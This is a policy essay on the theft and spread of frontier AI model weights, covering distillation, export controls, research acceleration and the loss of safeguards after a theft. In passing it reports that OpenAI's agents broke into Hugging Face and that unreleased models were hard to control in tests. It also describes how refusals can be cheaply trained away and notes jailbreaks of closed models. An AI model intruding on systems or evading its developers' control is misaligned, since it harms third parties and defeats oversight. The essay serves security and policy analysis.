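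CNAS is more open about the limits of the evidence. Measuring the effect properly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do relatively well on science and coding and worse on abstract puzzles, as one would expect from distillation, but CNAS concedes that Chinese companies may simply have focused on useful skills. It also argues that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't working. That is a reason to think distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, because collecting answers is cheap compared with training a frontier model and could be worth doing even if it saved only a few weeks.

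If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, it provides the equivalent of about 13 months of progress in methods, based on the past rate at which better methods halved compute needs every eight months. This is a rough upper bound on the lead erased. Leaders also make progress by adding chips, so each month of their lead represents more than a month of progress in methods, and the loss should be smaller than 13 months. A loss of several months is plausible, and Mahmood could be right, but nobody has shown it.

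Distillation cannot narrow the gap as much as theft can. A distiller has to wait until the leader gives customers access to the model, then collect its answers and train on them. A thief can skip all of this. The two are still partly substitutes, so stopping one makes the other more valuable. Suppose distillation keeps a follower seven months behind instead of twelve. A theft that cuts the gap to two months would then erase five months of the lead. If the labs stopped distillation and the gap widened to twelve months, the same theft would erase ten.

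## Do chip export controls still work if weights are stolen?

Chip export controls would still constrain a state that had stolen a frontier model, but they would hardly affect it if it wanted to run only a few copies. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. This leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips to train new models, and it limits how many copies of a finished model China can run at once. Stealing a model's weights removes the need for chips to train that model, but the limit on running copies applies to stolen and home-grown models alike.

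### The chips needed to run a stolen model

Suppose a stolen model has two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, so the file is 2 terabytes. To run the model at a useful speed, the thief has to hold all of it in the chips' own fast memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone need at least 15 chips. They would need at least eight chips at half a byte per parameter and 29 at two bytes.

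Servers usually hold eight chips, so the practical minimum is 16. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a deployment report, describes running K3, a real model with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about half a byte each, on this setup. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes on each chip, leaving 38 for everything else, including the text the model was working on. The model in the example would leave only 16 gigabytes per chip, so each copy could handle few long tasks at once. Thunder Compute, which sells access to chips, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 to many users.

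Almost any serious thief could afford the minimum hardware. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, just enough for the example model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 per chip-hour in late November, or about $1,400 a day for the server. A Chinese agency wouldn't need American chips, because 16 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which Epoch AI lists at 128 gigabytes of memory each, would also hold the model. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 of them in 2026, enough for nearly 27,000 copies.

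### How many copies could one data centre run?

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If we treat it as 81,000 chips with the H200's memory, it could run about 5,000 copies of a stolen model if each copy needed 16 chips, or about 1,300 if each needed 64.

Each copy can work on several tasks at once, so there can be more AI agents than copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, using a model like Kimi K2.6. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which works out at about 30 to 1,170 tokens a second for each one. The example model is about twice the size of K2.6, so it would produce about half as many.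 If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, Horinger could run between about 24,000 and 950,000 agents. The low end is more realistic because it is for requests with a lot of text to keep track of, which is typical of agents on long tasks. Even that may be too high, because Huawei's less mature software gets less out of its chips than their specifications suggest.

A question about weapon design needs one copy of the model, perhaps for a few hours. A cyber operation needs a few more. Chhabra (2025) described one such operation in Senate subcommittee testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, and at the campaign's peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. Assuming five requests a second and 500 tokens per request, the attackers needed 2,500 tokens a second. At the low estimate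 of speed, that takes about 170 chips, or 11 copies.

Chip controls can substantially limit the uses of stolen weights that need many chips. Replacing workers across an economy would take millions of agents, and automated AI research could use as many agents as the thief could run, plus chips for experiments. But the controls can't prevent a state from running the dozen copies that a cyber operation might need.

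### "Why America Wins"

The best-known argument that compute decides the race even after a theft comes from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In that scenario, China steals both finished weights and algorithmic secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028. The group's 2025 essay *Why America Wins* defends this outcome by arguing that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

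The essay estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and projects little change through 2027. American companies divide their chips among many competing projects, so this five-to-one advantage doesn't translate directly into a long lead. The essay assumes that China would start pooling its chips in 2026, until one national project had 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company would have 15–20%, so China would still be behind. The essay argues that more researchers wouldn't make up the difference, because they too would need chips to test their ideas.

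RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and points out that a country can employ only as many as its chips can run. With fewer chips, China could have a model as good as the best American one and still get much less work out of it. RAND wrote this about models that China trains itself, but it applies equally to stolen ones.

| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts |
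|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 75% | 15% | Advanced AI chips in 2024 |
| RAND | 77% | 12% | Total compute capacity |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 72% | About 10% | AI compute delivered since 2022, including Chinese-made chips |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Over 70% (five largest owners only) | Just over 5% | Compute owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips |

The 2026 figures in the last two rows, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), mostly support both arguments. RAND's text puts US compute at "roughly 10 times" China's, but its own percentages imply about six times, and the import figures suggest about seven. Smuggling explains much of the difference between Epoch's two figures for China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third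 of China's total.

If a Chinese national project pooled two-thirds of China's compute, as AI Futures Project assumed, it would now have about 7% of the world total instead of 10%. Pooling on that scale doesn't seem to have happened, since individual Chinese developers were still struggling to find chips in November 2026. But AI Futures Project may also have overestimated the leading American project's compute. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but rents some of it out, and Epoch AI found in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that much of the world's capacity doesn't go to the top labs.

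Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap in AI chip production soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. AI Futures Project thought that China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre, and conceded that China would therefore be in a strong position if AI progressed more slowly.

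RAND's argument is strongest for work across a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the AI memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If each country's share matches its share of chips delivered since 2022, the United States could run 24 to 123 million and China about 3 to 17 million. At the low end, that is about one agent for every seven American workers and one for every 200 or so Chinese workers.

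Three million agents could still do a great deal of espionage, weapons research and surveillance. China could also run many more by using the stolen model to train smaller ones. Epoch estimates that the same memory could run billions of agents based on efficient open models. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The limit on copies therefore weakens over time for any given level of ability, although it still matters at the frontier.

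### What the rules cover

The United States briefly had an export control on weights themselves. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a category, ECCN 4E091, that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Developers would have needed a licence to export these weights, and BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

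The control had little practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. Commerce removed the category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

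The licence requirement for exporting weights probably made little direct difference to theft, because thieves ignore licensing rules. It could have helped indirectly by discouraging developers from keeping copies in poorly protected foreign data centres. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (Clark, 2025) asked Congress to control certain weights and tighten controls on chips. Clark and Chhabra both spoke for Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that these controls would hold back.

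The United States both loosened and tightened its chip export policy in 2026. A January rule allowed case-by-case sales of H200s to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, which would add more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

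The November rule, by contrast, tightened controls. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries, which gave them computing power without importing the hardware. Chip suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already doing so must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that also accounts for the precision of its calculations. By my arithmetic, that is about 760 H200s.

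 That is enough to run 47 copies of the example model, so the rule does little to stop someone who needs only a few.

The rule matters much more for training. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but the new restrictions could push it into 2027. One source said American labs' defences against distillation had also delayed the model. These are companies' expectations in the first week of a new rule, so the real effect could be smaller, especially if the companies find other chips.

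### Does weak security waste the controls?

Chhabra told the subcommittee that Chinese labs use distillation to extract American companies' trade secrets and "compensate for their deficit in compute". Stealing weights could do this more directly. If a rival can take each new model, making it harder for the rival to train its own seems to achieve little.

How far this is true depends on how often the thief succeeds. In the earlier example, a follower eight months behind can get a stolen model running two months after the leader finishes it. Suppose chip controls slow the follower's own progress from the leader's pace to half that pace, which is roughly what Moonshot's longer release cycle would suggest.

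| Thefts over two years | Gap without controls | Gap with controls | Added by controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| One, at the start | 2 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| One every six months | 2 months | 3.5 months on average | 1.5 months |

The first two rows show the gap after two years. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the follower would speed up as the gap widened. But the comparison suggests that chip controls keep their benefit after a single theft and lose most of it if thefts are regular. A government that relies on the controls to preserve a lead therefore has a strong reason to prevent repeated thefts.

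The opposing argument is that controls matter more once weights leak. After a theft, a chip in China can run the best American model instead of a Chinese one, so each chip sold there is worth more to China. A million H200s could hold about 62,000 copies of the example model. With both countries using the same model, the ability to run more copies would also be one of the main advantages the United States had left.

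This is a good argument for keeping the controls after a theft, at least if the concern is China's economy or its AI research. It is a weak argument if the concern is cyber operations or weapon design, because China already has far more chips than those require.

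## Why does the theft of an unreleased, research-automating model matter more?

An unreleased model that speeds up AI research is a more valuable target than a public one. It is better than anything the thief could buy or download, and the thief can use it to build even better models. How much the thief gains depends heavily on how much computing power it has, because automated researchers need it to run experiments, just as human researchers do.

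### How internal models differ from public ones

An internal model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney argue that the theft of these models is the real risk to American interests, although public models such as ChatGPT get most of the attention. They reason that internal models are the true frontier of American AI, so China could use a stolen one to strengthen its military and economy. They also think that AI companies cannot protect these models without government help.

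*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. These sources are anonymous, and the article does not say how many months ahead the models are. There is also some public evidence of this gap, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

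Not every internal model is a big step up. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release, but the company still used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

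Outsiders can test an internal model only if the developer gives them access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their compute. Without such information, a government that learned of an internal model's theft might have little idea what the thief could now do. The theft might also stay hidden longer, since the thief could use the model for research without showing it to anyone.

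### How a head start grows

Suppose a developer finishes a model that makes its research five times as fast. Its nearest rival is ten months behind and still works at the old pace. In the ten months before the rival builds an equivalent model, the developer does research that would have taken fifty months at the old pace.

The rival is still ten months behind, but the gap in ability between the two sides' best models is now five times what a ten-month lag used to mean.

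If the rival steals the model and gets it running after two months, the developer will by then have done research that would have taken ten months at the old pace. If the rival has the same compute and know-how, it can now work five times as fast too, so the gap stays at ten months instead of growing to fifty. Each month of delay in using the stolen model puts the thief another five months behind, measured at the old pace, so slowing a thief down also matters more than before.

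### What a thief with a fifth of the compute could do

The AI Futures Project has modelled how much the need for chips limits research. In its extreme case, near-superintelligent AIs expand the pool of talent a thousandfold, with each AI as productive as the best human researchers, but progress becomes only 25 times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the same problem. The rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

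L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If compute stays fixed, a thousandfold rise in labour makes progress about 45 times as fast, which is higher than AI Futures Project's figure but still far below a thousand. A fivefold speed-up requires about 19 times as much labour.

Suppose the thief has a fifth of the leader's compute, roughly the ratio of China's compute to America's. If it somehow had as much research labour as the leader, it would progress at 0.2^0.45, or about 48%, of the leader's pace, which is 2.4 times the old pace in the example.

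But the thief's AI researchers also run on chips. With a fifth of the leader's compute, the thief can run only about a fifth as many of them. Because its labour and compute are both a fifth of the leader's, so is its pace, which is no faster than the leader's was before it had the model. The 48% figure is more realistic while people still do or direct much of the research, and the 20% figure once AI does nearly all of it.

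The table continues the example to the end of the tenth month. It measures everything in months of research at the old pace.

| Rival's position | Its pace after the theft | Gap after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | – | 50 months |
| Theft, a fifth of the compute and a fifth of the labour | 1 | 42 months |
| Theft, a fifth of the compute and equal labour | 2.4 | 31 months |
| Theft, equal compute and labour | 5 | 10 months |

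On these assumptions, a thief with a fifth of the leader's compute saves 8 to 19 months of research at the old pace, but the leader's advantage keeps growing. The pooled Chinese project that AI Futures Project imagines would do better. It would have at least half the leading American company's compute and progress at half to three-quarters of that company's pace.

The formula leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find as research advances. This would help a thief, because a follower still has easier discoveries ahead of it. The formula also leaves out the serious handicap of a thief who has only the weights and must build on its own training recipe, which may be worse than the leader's. The difference in compute may also grow. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has compute commitments of $895.4 billion,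 none of which a thief would get by stealing the weights.

### How much do current models speed up research?

The fivefold speed-up is hypothetical. The best evidence about a real lab comes from Anthropic, where progress seems about twice as fast as it used to be.

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

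The evaluators found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The evaluators guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

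These figures cover well-specified tasks, so research that is harder to score may not have sped up as much. The public also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it thinks its research data would be useful to a rival even without the weights.

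In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading is hard to sustain once internal models are included. But even METR did not have unrestricted access to those models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

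A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that speed-up from the METR figure. Developers improve their models through better methods and more training compute, so doubling the overall rate means improving methods perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better methods, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find raises the present figure to around ten. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This gives the estimate some support, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

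Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that extra compute would also speed up progress. Counting it brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that conclusion does not cover compute for experiments.

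How much a thief would gain depends a good deal on who is right in this dispute, because a thief can copy the model but not the chips. If Tadepalli is right, more than half of Anthropic's acceleration would stay with Anthropic.

### What Anthropic has reported about its own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, mostly measured work inside the company. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

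In one test, Claude had to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was.

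Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A stolen model like this would therefore give a thief a lot of fast labour, but the thief would still need good researchers to direct it, which the leading Chinese labs have and most criminal groups lack.

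Some academics distrust these claims. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complaining that big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming to be ahead. METR's later assessment partly addresses this objection, because its evaluators took no payment from Anthropic and made their own estimate.

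On 10 November, Anthropic went further and said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy requires the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

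Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing a doubling or by expecting one. It based its announcement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The announcement is thus largely a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to check it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking those models had not.

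If the true speed-up is about two, a ten-month head start equals twenty months of research at the old pace, well short of the fifty in the example. But the speed-up could grow quickly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra warns that the speed-up could compound as better models do more of the research.

### Does keeping a model internal reduce the risk?

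Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Doing so would prevent distillation through customer accounts and could make theft harder. A developer that doesn't serve a model to customers can keep copies in fewer data centres and run the model on an isolated network.

The risk of theft depends heavily on how the developer uses the model. Agents that write code and run experiments need access to the company's code, data and chips, and each connection gives an intruder another possible route to the model. Isolating the model would be safer but would slow the research that makes it valuable, so a developer in a close race has a reason not to do it.

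The model may also be hard to contain. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and Mills's sources say the newest ones were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. A thief would have the same problem, probably with less knowledge of the model's failings. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the main phase of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

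Withholding a model also makes a successful theft more valuable. Suppose a stolen copy takes two months to get running. If a free equivalent is three months away, the thief gains one month. If the developer withholds the model, followers cannot distil it, and the free equivalent might take seven months to appear, so the thief would gain five months. The developer would then have to cut the chance of theft by four-fifths to keep the thief's expected gain the same.

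The extra four months are only an assumption, and the true figure depends on how much followers rely on distillation. A developer that also isolates the model might well reduce the risk enough to offset the extra months, but one that withholds the model from customers while connecting it to most of its own research systems probably would not.

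## What happens when stolen weights lose their safeguards and spread?

A thief who runs a stolen model on its own chips immediately escapes the developer's monitoring and account bans, and can train away the model's refusals fairly cheaply. How much harm follows depends mainly on who holds the copy, and that can change if the first thief sells it, shares it or loses it to another thief.

### Which safeguards survive a theft

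Some safeguards run on the developer's servers, while others are part of the weights.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, account bans and identity checks | The developer's servers | Gone at once |
| Filters that screen requests and answers | Separate programs on those servers | Gone, unless the thief takes them too and chooses to use them |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Present until the thief trains them away |
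| Gaps in the model's knowledge | The weights | Present, and harder to fill |

Someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Removing the refusals can cost very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of compute. Today's frontier models are much larger, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise. But once one group has done this, it can give a copy without the safeguards to people who couldn't have made it themselves.

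A theft from a leading American lab would remove stronger safeguards than most open-weight models have. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found slightly stronger safeguards in GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an attack step by step when the request did not sound malicious.

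The safeguards on closed models also fail sometimes. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get past the refusals of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer can fix such gaps in a model it controls, but not in a stolen copy. The copy may also help attackers misuse the original. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and a stolen copy would be even more similar to the original than those models are.

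### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and this safeguard remains if the weights are stolen. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added after training. The paper suggests that collecting good enough data to reteach the knowledge could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That would stop many amateurs, but not a state or a rich criminal group.

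Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering and suppressed a subject during the main phase of training, using medical texts as the test case. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training as a model protected by filtering alone. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so it is unclear how well this result would carry over to them.

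*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that further training may recover harmful abilities that developers tried to filter out of biology models. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a document or through a search tool.

Moonshot found that its model Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Before releasing the weights, the company removed security-related data from the later stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

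Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the earlier K3's score as 33.3%. Without the cuts, the extra training would therefore have added about 57 points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. An attacker who wanted a higher-scoring model could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%.

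Much of the remaining ability probably comes from programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so the cuts did not affect what K3 had already learned. Biology may be easier to filter, since a coding assistant needs little virology. A closed developer could reduce the harm from a theft in the same way, but its model would be less useful to biologists and security teams with legitimate questions.

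### What a stolen model adds to the free ones

In July, NIST compared the hacking abilities of American closed models and the open-weight Kimi K3. The comparison was fairly direct because NIST's testers switched off the closed models' separate filters. The best closed model turned known browser flaws into attacks that could run the attacker's own code in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated company network without active defenders, two of the American models completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and K3 completed it once.

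K3.1 Pro is much better at this than K3, so the gap between those American models and the best free one has probably narrowed. In some respects, the gap had nearly closed by August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. A thief would gain most at that last step.

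*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier gives defenders time to prepare, especially if they can use the best closed models. A theft could end that head start as soon as the thief got the model running.

The gain in biology is harder to judge. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Open-weight models have been close behind closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2025 test of practical biology knowledge in which the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model.

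According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but did not reach the company's next threshold, which covers help for experts and novel weapons. K3.1 Pro now matches a newer Anthropic model on a general index. If its biology is about as good, anyone with enough chips can already use it to get much of what a stolen Opus 4.8 would offer. Stealing a model that had passed the next threshold would add far more, and an internal model might be the first to pass it. The thief would still need a laboratory, materials and people who could do the work.

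### Who holds the copy

Zhang describes dangerous groups by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A stolen model mainly supplies the first two, so it should help most where a group has people and money but few experts. One such group was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had ample funds and its own laboratories. It killed people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to spread anthrax failed.

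Most criminal groups want money rather than mass death, so a ransomware gang would probably use a stolen model to attack more companies at once. A successful gang could easily afford to rent a server large enough to run the model. A gang also has less to lose than a government from a reckless attack, because it has no hospitals or power stations to protect from retaliation.

A state that steals a model is far more likely to lose control of the model or the weights if it hands copies to several agencies and their contractors, and connects the model to live systems within days. It could reduce that risk by keeping the model on an isolated network, giving only a small team access and testing it thoroughly before using it.

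Writers on AI risk often worry about a model passing to a "less safety-conscious" actor. The phrase should refer to things one could check, at least in principle: whether the holder tests the model before using it, whether anyone watches what its agents do, how many people can copy the file, and whether somebody has the authority to shut it down.

There is some evidence that Chinese holders would do worse on these points. The Next Web reports that Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It also cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

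But a rival state has its own reasons for caution. Its banks and power stations are vulnerable to the same attacks, and a government that values control has little reason to want an AI system it cannot control. It might also suspect that the American developer trained hidden behaviour into the model.

Chinese companies and officials have recently acted on some of these concerns. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. It also helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which recommends suspending the release of models that cross certain danger thresholds. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne.

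This is decent evidence that Chinese developers and officials worry about dangerous models spreading, but much weaker evidence about how an intelligence agency would use a stolen model in secret. Outside researchers could not test that model, and the public would not hear about accidents. We also can't assume that the developer handled the model carefully before the theft, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

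### How a stolen copy could spread

Secondary proliferation is the spread of stolen weights beyond the first thief. It could happen by sale, gift, further theft or public leak, and any of these can lead to another.

The best precedent for selling stolen weights is the nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In 1975, Khan took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco. Pakistan used the designs in its own nuclear programme. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold designs and parts to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. The network operated until American and British agencies intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. Khan confessed the following year.

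A state that shares a stolen model with an ally risks having it spread further, because the ally may fail to secure it or may pass it on to others. China reportedly gave Pakistan the design of a nuclear weapon in the early 1980s, and a copy turned up in Libya about twenty years later.

The thief may also fail to keep the weights secure. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to sell hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. It attracted few bids, and in April 2017 it published a large set of the tools for free. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England. In June 2017, the NotPetya attack, which both governments blamed on Russia,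 also used EternalBlue and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate.

The NSA is among the most capable intelligence agencies in the world, yet its own hacking tools leaked, so we should not expect a foreign agency to keep a stolen model safe indefinitely. Weights are much larger than hacking tools, which makes a quiet second theft harder, but contractors could make it easier. In February 2024, internal files from I-Soon, a private company that hacked for Chinese government agencies, appeared online.

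Stolen weights spread fastest through a public leak. Meta began offering its LLaMA models to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and a copy was on the internet about a week later. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but new ones kept appearing. By mid-March, programmers had the smaller models running on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned one for less than $600. No major harm seems to have followed, and Meta made the next version free to download that July. A leak in 2026 of a model that can break into company networks might well do more harm.

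Every new holder is another possible source of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder's copy has a 5% chance of leaking to the public in a year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one holder, 23% for five and 40% for ten.

### Why nobody can recall a copy, and what limits the damage

When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, it let the United States take away its centrifuges, so it could no longer use them. A thief who hands back stolen model weights, however, may have kept a copy or already given one away. Investigators of the Khan network found digital weapon designs on its members' computers and could not establish who else had them. The developer of a stolen model would have the same difficulty tracing copies, even if the thief were caught and willing to cooperate.

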